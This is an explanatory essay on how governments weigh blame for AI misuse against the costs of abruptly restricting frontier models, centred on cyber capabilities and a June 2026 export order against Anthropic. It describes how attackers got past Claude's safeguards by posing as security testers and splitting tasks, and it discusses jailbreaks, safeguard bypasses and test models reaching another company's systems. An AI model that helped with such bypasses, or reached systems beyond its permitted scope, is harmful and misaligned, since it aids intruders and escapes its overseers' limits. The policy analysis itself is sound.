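# How governments decide whether to restrict frontier AI models: blame for misuse against the costs of abrupt intervention

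## The choice governments face when a model can help attackers and defenders

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In 2026, frontier models include the leading versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. People use these models to write, program and do research. Companies also run them as agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software with little or no human help.

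A government that learns a frontier model has an ability that is dangerous if misused can make two mistakes. It can leave the model in use, and if criminals then use it to break into a hospital network, the public will ask why nobody stopped them. Or it can cut the model off overnight, which also takes it away from the people who protect the hospital network.

Computer security made the question urgent because frontier models have become good at finding mistakes in software, including some that let an outsider take control of a machine.

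### Access, safeguards and jailbreaks

Anyone who has a model's weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training, can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access over the internet, so every request passes through the company's systems. The company can log the request, refuse it, or close the account that sent it. It can also withdraw the model from everyone within hours, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after a US export-control order.

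Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with enough hardware, run it privately. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* lists the attractions, which include lower cost, freedom to customise, and a model that no provider can change or shut down. Governments can't shut it down either, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, sees in this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", where misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm.

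Developers try to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that these safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works for a few requests, while a universal one works for very many and in effect removes the safeguards. The developer's filters and monitoring do not apply to an open-weight model, because users run it on machines the developer does not control. A skilled user can also train the refusals away.

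### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first well-documented case of large-scale misuse involved a model that a company hosted and monitored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

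A human operator chose the target. Instances of Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person then reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then collected passwords, tried them on other machines, copied databases and sorted the stolen material by its value as intelligence. In one sequence Anthropic describes, which ran from the first scan to a foothold inside the network, the model worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work over the whole campaign.

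The attackers got past the safeguards by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the operation into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. The model also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results by hand.

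The 80 to 90 per cent figure rests on the company's own view of request volumes and timing, and it measures the model's share of the work, not how well the work went. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of AI export controls by two University of Surrey academics, adds that independent analysts found the tools simple and largely open source. The coordination and the volume were new. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a model can do most of the work of an intrusion, but much weaker evidence that a state-backed group needed the model to get in.

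It also does not settle whether a government should have restricted Claude. The safeguards failed long enough for the campaign to start. But Anthropic could see the activity because it hosted the model, and over ten days it closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and involved the authorities.

### What tests showed in 2026

Cases like this are rare, so officials rely heavily on tests. The usual method is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into from start to finish. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber defence, published figures that Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a realistic company network to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed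 nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier, but no public model finished the attack. A full attempt cost about £65. The models did worse at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and their activity was fairly easy to detect.

Those figures were out of date within weeks. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second cyber range in 3 of 10.

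AISI also tracks the length of task that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the length by nearly three over a year, and the second by nearly six. The next two models exceeded both trends. The exact numbers are uncertain because only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, but the direction isn't in much doubt.

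The newest result came on 1 December. AISI had spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and costing about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. Peter Haigh responded in a post for the NCSC, calling the result a major step change that "demands a response".

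AISI tested these models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights, not what an ordinary customer gets.

Evidence from real networks arrived more slowly. At the start of November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had seen no corresponding rise in exploitation despite the many newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, also reports that they used hacking frameworks designed for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. An order against a hosted American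 model might affect the resellers' customers, but it would not stop an attacker from using an open model already on their own machine.

### One skill, two uses

Attackers and defenders find flaws in software the same way. A person or a model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, builds an input to trigger the failure and checks what happens. An attacker then uses the input to break in, while a defender sends it to the maintainer, who needs it to reproduce the fault and confirm that the repair works.

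In an AISI defensive project on a cloud system, a frontier model found a chain of five steps by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in model usage, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine, previously known only to attackers, in time for a patch. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to work through the data from the espionage campaign. Governments want these tools too. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes official trials of frontier models for defending the public sector.

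This makes safeguards hard to design. "Find the weakness in this server and prove that it is real" is a normal instruction from either a security tester or a thief. A filter strict enough to stop the thief also stops the tester, and the attackers of 2025 got through by claiming to be testers.

Attackers and defenders may not gain equally from the same model. An attacker can run an agent on a stranger's network and accept that something may break, but a hospital can't take that risk with its own network. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks would probably grow as a result. Finding flaws is also faster than fixing them. However, the head of the NCSC pointed out in November that the Linux kernel project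 had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Well-staffed defenders may come out ahead while small organisations with old systems fall behind, which is roughly what Woodward and Rogoyski conclude.

### Two errors

A government makes an error of inaction if it leaves a model available when restricting it would have prevented more harm than the restriction caused, and an error of overreaction if it imposes a restriction that does more harm than it prevents. Identifying either error requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under the other choice, which nobody can observe. A break-in carried out with a model's help does not prove an error of inaction, because the attacker might have managed with another model or with none, and a month with few attacks after a restriction does not prove that the restriction worked.

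Much therefore depends on substitution, the use of another available model for the same purpose when one is restricted. A restriction prevents little if attackers can switch easily, and it does little harm to defenders if they can too. The worst case for a government is that attackers immediately switch to a downloaded model while a bank's security team waits months for its lawyers to approve a replacement.

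Abrupt restrictions tend to cause three problems. First, trusted users and others the government had no wish to stop lose access, which interrupts their work. Second, relations with allies suffer. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, writing as president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote that foreign users faced a choice between American models they could lose at any time and weaker alternatives, largely Chinese. Third, defensive work slows down, so flaws that the model would have found stay open for longer. Advance notice reduces all three problems because users can prepare, but it also gives attackers time to use the model before they lose access.

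The size of the third cost is uncertain. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national defence, but they concede that basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords still account for most successful intrusions. This weakens both the case for restricting a model and the case against it.

### Instruments and institutions

Officials have six main instruments, the mildest of which is a non-binding request that a company hold something back. In a voluntary agreement, a developer promises something in advance, such as giving government testers access before release. Trusted access lets vetted organisations use a model, or some of its abilities, that the public cannot. Export control requires a government licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign persons, and an "is-informed" letter imposes that requirement on one company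 immediately, without public rulemaking. An emergency shutdown order would require a company to switch a model off for domestic users too. Standing law sets duties and penalties before a crisis.

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when it acted in June 2026. Froman blames that gap for the use of legal tools made for other purposes, which he calls "ad hoc legal contortions".

The US Commerce Department administers most export controls on commercial technology. It also includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. The department therefore has both a source of technical evidence and one of the strongest legal tools. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, so it has an interest in both attack and defence.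 The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA leads the development of a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Under the same order, the government asks developers to give it 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it.

AISI cannot license or ban a model. Its influence comes from its measurements, some of which it makes jointly with CAISI. In July 2026 the two assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST reports that the model never reached the most serious stage of exploitation in 41 test tasks, while the strongest models reached it in an average of 20 tasks.

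### Dates in 2026

- **30 March:** The NCSC publishes its figures on simulated attacks.
- **April:** AISI reports the first completion of "The Last Ones", by Claude Mythos Preview.
- **2 June:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary review of frontier models.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department sends Anthropic an is-informed letter; the company disables its Mythos and Fable models for all users.
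- **26 June:** A second letter exempts certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos.
- **1 July:** International access to Fable returns, with tighter safeguards.
- **July:** OpenAI discloses that models under test reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.
- **23 July:** AISI and CAISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3.
- **24 November:** The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.
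- **1 December:** AISI reports that two OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy.

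## Why officials are blamed differently for acting and for failing to act

An official's decision about a frontier model can prevent attacks, interrupt people's work or leave flaws open. It also exposes the official to hearings, headlines, angry allies and perhaps resignation. If the personal consequences always matched the public ones, fear of blame would push officials towards good decisions. They often don't match, so that fear can push officials to restrict a model when they shouldn't, or to fail to act when they should.

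### The public's calculation

Four quantities describe the choice over, say, one year. Let p be the chance of serious misuse of the model, L the loss if it happens, r the share of that risk that a restriction would remove, and C the full cost of the restriction, including the flaws that defenders would otherwise have found. A government that wants the best expected outcome for the public should restrict the model if

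p × r × L > C

Test results like AISI's are evidence about p and, to some extent, L, but they are poor evidence about r, which depends on what attackers can use instead. If 80 per cent of would-be attackers can switch to an equally useful model, and half of the rest keep their access through resellers or stolen accounts, the restriction stops one attacker in ten, so r is about 10 per cent however dangerous the model is.

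Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of a loss (p) is 1 per cent and the size of the loss (L) is $10 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million. A restriction that removes 10 per cent of the risk (r) prevents $10 million of that expected loss. If the restriction costs $50 million, the government should leave the model in use, because the restriction would have to remove half of the risk to break even.

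Substitution can also lower the cost of a restriction. If defenders can switch to an equally good model within days, C might fall to $5 million, and the same weak restriction would be worth imposing.

The result depends heavily on guesses. If the plausible loss is $100 billion, the restriction prevents $100 million in expected losses and passes easily. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a rare event precisely, so one honest analyst might put it at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. That disagreement is as large as the bias in the next example, so outsiders would find the bias hard to detect.

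### The official's calculation

Suppose an official counts each dollar of misuse loss as ten, because a successful attack could end the official's career but a week of customer complaints could not. The $10 million benefit then counts as $100 million. That exceeds the $50 million cost, so the official restricts the model, and the public loses $40 million on average.

Any weight above five flips this decision. What matters is the weight on misuse relative to the weight on the costs of restricting, which can be called w:

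w × p × r × L > C

The official will tend to overreact if w is above one, and to do too little if it is below one because the official mostly fears the developer, its customers and foreign governments. With w at one tenth, the official would reject even a restriction that removed all of the risk in the example, since its $100 million benefit would count as only $10 million. Most of the dispute about officials' incentives is about the size of w and what changes it.

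### The value of waiting

Officials rarely have to decide once and for all. They can order tests and decide afterwards, or pause the model while the testers work.

In a variant of the example, there is a one-in-ten chance that the model is dangerous enough that restricting it would prevent $100 million of expected losses. Otherwise, a restriction would prevent nothing. The average benefit is still $10 million, so a government that must choose immediately should leave the model in use. With a reliable test, it could restrict the model only in the bad case, gaining $50 million after costs. That happens one time in ten, so the test is worth up to $5 million.

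Testing often doesn't require a pause, because testers can work while everyone else keeps using the model. In that case, a pause adds only protection during the testing. If misuse is equally likely in every week, a two-week pause brings one twenty-sixth of the yearly benefit, less than $400,000, at one twenty-sixth of the yearly cost, nearly $2 million. A pause makes more sense if the danger is concentrated in those two weeks, for instance because someone has just published a universal jailbreak and the developer needs time to fix it.

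Some of the costs may also remain after officials lift the order. A bank that loses a security tool overnight may switch to another supplier and stay there, and an allied government that has lost access once will plan for losing it again.

Failing to act can also cause permanent harm, because nobody can recall stolen medical records or published model weights. Caution is therefore worth more before a developer publishes a model's weights than for a hosted model.

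### The theory of blame avoidance

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' "negativity bias", a tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward issues off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing the decision to someone else, or joining the popular side once they know which it is. They also give up discretion, even when using it could win them credit.

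Politicians sometimes give up power over a decision to avoid being blamed for it. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) gives examples. Congress let commissions draw up lists of military bases to close, and members could only accept or reject a list as a whole. Several European countries passed laws that cut pensions automatically as people live longer, so that no minister had to announce a cut. The equivalent for frontier models would be an outside laboratory whose test score determines whether a model is restricted, or a capability threshold that triggers a restriction. But Swedish and German politicians softened their automatic pension cuts shortly before elections, and a government could suspend a capability threshold just as easily.

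Politicians who deflect blame to keep public support may lose more of it than if they had accepted the blame. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership.

Weaver's theory does not settle whether w is above or below one. Voters who are sensitive to losses could punish the government for a cyberattack or for the sudden disappearance of a tool that thousands of companies use, since both are losses. Settling this requires a further claim about which losses voters notice and trace back to the government.

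### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on that point comes from floods and hurricanes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in more than 3,000 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself over time and removed the national swing in each election. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose, and an increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county went with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra calculated that raising relief spending nationally by 1 per cent, or about $122 million over four years, would win some 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000.

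Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and training, had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief but only $195 million on preparedness.

They also tested possible reasons. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, so the delay before the benefits arrive is probably not the main explanation. Larger projects did no better. Voters did respond to relief that went directly to individuals, but showed no significant response to collective relief such as clearing debris.

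Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, reject the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. They point out that election results cannot distinguish voters who dislike prevention from voters who never heard about it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated a hypothetical governor who either had or had not raised spending on prevention and on relief, and who paid for any increase with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising prevention spending increased support for the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did. Their 2023 survey of 2,104 people also found a strong preference for prevention, so the pandemic probably does not explain the result.

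Survey respondents can easily reward a hypothetical governor, but Gilens and colleagues also have some evidence from real votes. They found eleven general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve measures devoted to disaster preparedness. Voters passed 82 per cent of these, compared with 75 per cent of all measures that state legislatures put to voters in general elections over a similar period.

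The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Everyone in the survey knew what the governor had done, whereas few people in the counties knew who had paid for the levee, and after a storm nobody could see the flood it had prevented. Voters may value prevention and still reward only what they hear about in the news or receive as a payment. Officials may also misread voters. Gilens and colleagues cite work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

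A government laboratory that tests frontier models is like a levee, in that it works quietly and people don't see the harms it prevents. An order to withdraw a famous model is also prevention, but it makes the news the same day. A government that follows these incentives would spend too little on testing and be too ready to issue dramatic orders.

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2019) that leaders who feel vulnerable to voters often overreact or underreact on purpose. Scholars had usually treated both as mistakes. In his account, leaders overreact to please the public or to look resolute, and they underreact to avoid blame. Underreaction can then lead to deliberate overreaction, because a minister who ignores a risk for a year and then has to answer for it has a reason to make the eventual response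 look large.

Maor accepts that some disproportionate responses work. His *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines overreaction as a policy that imposes real or perceived social costs without offsetting benefits. Under that definition, an allied government that loses access and a minister at home who feels safer could honestly disagree about whether the same order was an overreaction.

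### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators have long had to choose which of two errors to risk. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. If the agency approves a harmful drug, the injured patients can be identified and may testify before Congress. If it delays a good one, some patients die of their disease, and their families usually never learn that a treatment was awaiting approval.

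Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the cost of delay in approving new drugs. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's review. Congress acted after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe, even though the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old law, apart from supplies given to some doctors for trials.

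Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by fitting a statistical model to the earlier years, using the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 a year for the later period. He concluded that patients lost far more by missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss equalled a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

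That estimate deserves some caution because introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributes this earlier fall to market conditions, using a model he fitted to only fifteen annual observations. He also leaves the law's effects on drug safety to a separate study. His article is therefore evidence that proof of effectiveness was expensive, but much weaker evidence that the agency was too careful about dangerous drugs.

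Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) used data on the death and disability each disease causes to calculate the chance that would minimise expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer it was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, because patients with no other treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails. The usual standard was therefore much too strict for that disease. It was somewhat too lax for prostate cancer, where the best threshold was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent.

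*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo 2015), an earlier version of the work, describes how to run the calculation backwards. An analyst starts from the threshold the agency uses and works out what relative costs would make it the best choice. This shows how heavily the agency implicitly weighs each error. Similarly, if a government published its estimates of p, r, L and C for a frontier model, anyone could calculate the smallest w that would justify restricting it (five in the worked example). But governments seldom publish such estimates, and a team judging a new model has a few weeks of tests, while the FDA has trials with thousands of patients.

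Regulators keep old habits even when they adopt newer statistics. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, discusses the agency's draft guidance for trials that combine new results with prior evidence. The first method in the draft still bases a trial's design on its rate of false approvals.

The FDA has faced pressure both to approve drugs and to hold them back. In an oral history published by the agency, a former official recalls a 1974 Senate hearing at which several FDA reviewers complained of pressure to approve drugs they considered unproven or unsafe. Congress later let the agency charge companies fees to fund faster reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that this produced a combined gain of $18 billion to $31 billion for patients and producers. Hiring more reviewers can shorten delays without accepting weaker evidence.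 Similarly, more model testers could let governments decide sooner whether to restrict an AI model, without lowering the standard of evidence.

The most striking exception is the approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval brought unprecedented net benefits. The agency may have moved so quickly because, unusually, the victims of delay were in the news every day.

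The analogy with drug approval breaks down because a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, whereas in most countries a new model stays on the market until somebody restricts it. When the FDA approves a harmful drug, the harm is visible and results from the agency's own action. Its caution could therefore come from fear of visible harm or fear of causing harm by acting, and its record on drugs can't show which. With a hosted model, the two fears favor different decisions. Fear of visible harm favors restricting the model, because misuse is easier to see than the damage from a restriction. Fear of causing harm by acting favors leaving the model alone, because the damage from a restriction follows directly from a government order, while misuse follows from inaction.

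### Harm done by acting

People tend to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by a failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. If people mainly blame those who act, officials are likely to be too slow to restrict models.

In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a child at risk of dying from a disease, and a vaccine that would prevent the disease but could itself kill the child. Many were reluctant to vaccinate even when the vaccine was much less likely to kill the child than the disease was. A year later, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron gave people pairs of stories with the same motives and outcome. In one story a person did something harmful, and in the other the person let the harm happen. Participants often judged the harmful act to be more immoral.

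A restriction fits this pattern well. The order is dated and signed, and if a hospital is hacked through a flaw that the withdrawn model would have found, the hospital can point to the order. If the government leaves the model in use and a criminal uses it to cause harm, the criminal will take much of the blame, as will the developer whose safeguards failed.

These findings apply only partly to officials, for two reasons. The participants judged private people, whereas a security minister has a duty to protect the public, and failing in that duty looks much worse than merely standing by. Officials can also turn an omission into an act without intending to. If a minister holds a meeting about a dangerous model and decides to do nothing, the minutes will record that decision.

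None of the experiments or election studies described here involved AI. To test blame for AI decisions directly, researchers could describe the same cyberattack to several groups, vary whether the government had received a warning and whether it had restricted the model, and ask how much blame each party deserved. They could run a matching experiment about a hospital that lost its security tool. Until someone compares blame in the two cases, any estimate of w for frontier models relies on analogy.

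### Which pressure should win

Even without that test, the theory gives reasons to expect different behaviour in different circumstances.

A prior warning about a model's dangers should push officials towards restriction, because those who do nothing cannot plead ignorance if there is a record of the warning. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had reached another company's systems, for example, officials could no longer call a similar event unforeseeable. Warnings about the harm restriction would cause should likewise discourage it. If hospitals have told a ministry in writing that they depend on a model, the ministry will find it harder to describe the damage from an abrupt order as unexpected.

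People find it easier to assign blame for a loss when they can picture a named victim. Healy and Malhotra's finding about direct payments suggests the same, though it concerns benefits to voters rather than injuries. After a serious attack, journalists can find the patients whose operations a hospital cancelled. They can also find companies that lost their accounts after a restriction, but not the people whom an undiscovered flaw will hurt next year. Officials' fear of being blamed for inaction should therefore rise sharply after an attack, even if the attack has barely changed the best estimate of p.

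Before an attack, a concentrated industry has an advantage over the future victims of misuse, who don't know who they are. A few developers and their largest customers know exactly what a restriction would cost them, and they can afford lawyers and lobbyists. This should favour inaction, especially when a proposed rule would cover every developer. The industry is less united against an order that targets one company, because competitors may pick up that company's customers.

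Rivalry with another state can strengthen the case for restricting a model or for leaving it available. Officials may fear that a hostile intelligence service will use the model, which makes leaving it available look careless, or that customers abroad will switch to the rival's models, which makes restricting it look self-defeating. Restricting foreigners' access is politically attractive because the people who lose it can't vote in the next election. The June 2026 order against Anthropic used export controls, which target foreign access, but the company responded by disabling the models for everyone.

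### What the theory predicts

If governments mainly fear visible misuse, they would probably do little about a capability while it appears only in technical reports, then act abruptly once a warning becomes public. They would also prefer arrangements that spread responsibility, such as relying on a company's promise or an outside laboratory's verdict. When repairing the damage from an abrupt order, they would start with the users who complain loudest, who may not be the ones doing the most important defensive work.

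If omission bias and industry pressure dominate, governments are likely to leave models in use even after clear warnings, ask for more proof, and choose the mildest measure available.

Blame can seem to explain any decision afterwards if we pick whichever pressure fits. Evidence against this explanation would include a government restricting a model before any public alarm, after publishing an estimate of the restriction's benefits and harms. It would also include a government leaving a model alone after a visible attack because it had concluded that attackers would switch to another model.

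Officials may act abruptly for reasons other than avoiding blame. They may have secret intelligence that makes p or L much higher than outsiders think, in which case a restriction that looks excessive could be correct. They may also be wrong. LSE's *Crisis management and disproportionate policy rhetoric and doctrines*, a summary of Maor's work, distinguishes disproportionate responses that leaders choose from those caused by limited information and attention.

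The most useful clue to an official's motives is how they treat r. If attackers can download an equivalent model, an official who wants to reduce harm has no reason to restrict this one, however large p and L are. An official who wants to avoid blame may restrict it anyway, because having acted helps them after an attack, whether or not the restriction could have worked. Officials who overlooked the equivalent model should lift the restriction when someone points it out.

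## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

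Anthropic argued from the first day that other public models could give an attacker the same help. If so, r was close to zero and the order could prevent very little. The department kept the order in force for 18 days.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to its Project Glasswing partners, vetted organisations that defend software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials did not object. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a stronger claim from Anthropic, that the government had explicitly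 approved the release. The public accounts don't settle whether officials approved the release or only didn't object to it.

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards while stress-testing it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because he feared attacks on the financial system. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

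Cai and Haslett (2026) give a slightly different account in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, reporting that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night and the next morning.

On Friday, senior officials met and then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They say they heard he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls false. A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for him around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. Amodei spoke to officials three times.

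The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. A senior White House official later said that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours, while the company complained about a 90-minute ultimatum. Both can be true, since more than four hours passed between the first call and the letter.

Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not identify foreign nationals in the United States by their location, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., while the company's older models stayed available.

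The export controls had the same effect as a domestic shutdown order, cutting off Americans as well. This can hardly have been an unwelcome surprise to officials, who had spent the afternoon asking Anthropic to withdraw the models.

### What the bypass showed

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the bypass as narrow and said it amounted to asking for ordinary defensive work on a particular piece of code. According to the statement, the bypass turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

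Anthropic published a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), at the end of the month. Unlike the first statement, it reports that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could write the same demonstration.

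Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. Anthropic had given her the report and could choose who saw it. Nearly 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter against the order. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that they described Anthropic's models as good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

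The government's case does not depend on those particular flaws. Anthropic had called Mythos's abilities too dangerous for general release, and it presented Fable's safeguards as the reason the public could have the same underlying model. Two days after Fable's release, Amazon, which had billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic's success, reported a way through those safeguards. If an ordinary-looking request could get past the filters, a cleverer one might get much further. A White House official said that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

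Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself, because a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced with what other models produce, while officials compared what Fable could do if its safeguards failed completely with what other models can do, so both could be right. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) draws a related distinction between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive ability at all. Hoefer takes the second approach seriously because a government that waits for proof may act after the ability has spread. That argument is weaker for a hosted model, which the company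 can withdraw later, although nobody can withdraw an exploit that a user has already copied.

So the main question is how likely a narrow bypass was to lead to a broad one. The evidence on this favours Anthropic. Before release, testers from the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and nobody had found one by 30 June.

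Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the department, which has cited CAISI's analysis in defending the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The strongest safeguards in the industry can still be too weak for its most dangerous model, but the department could have said so if that was its reasoning.

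### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

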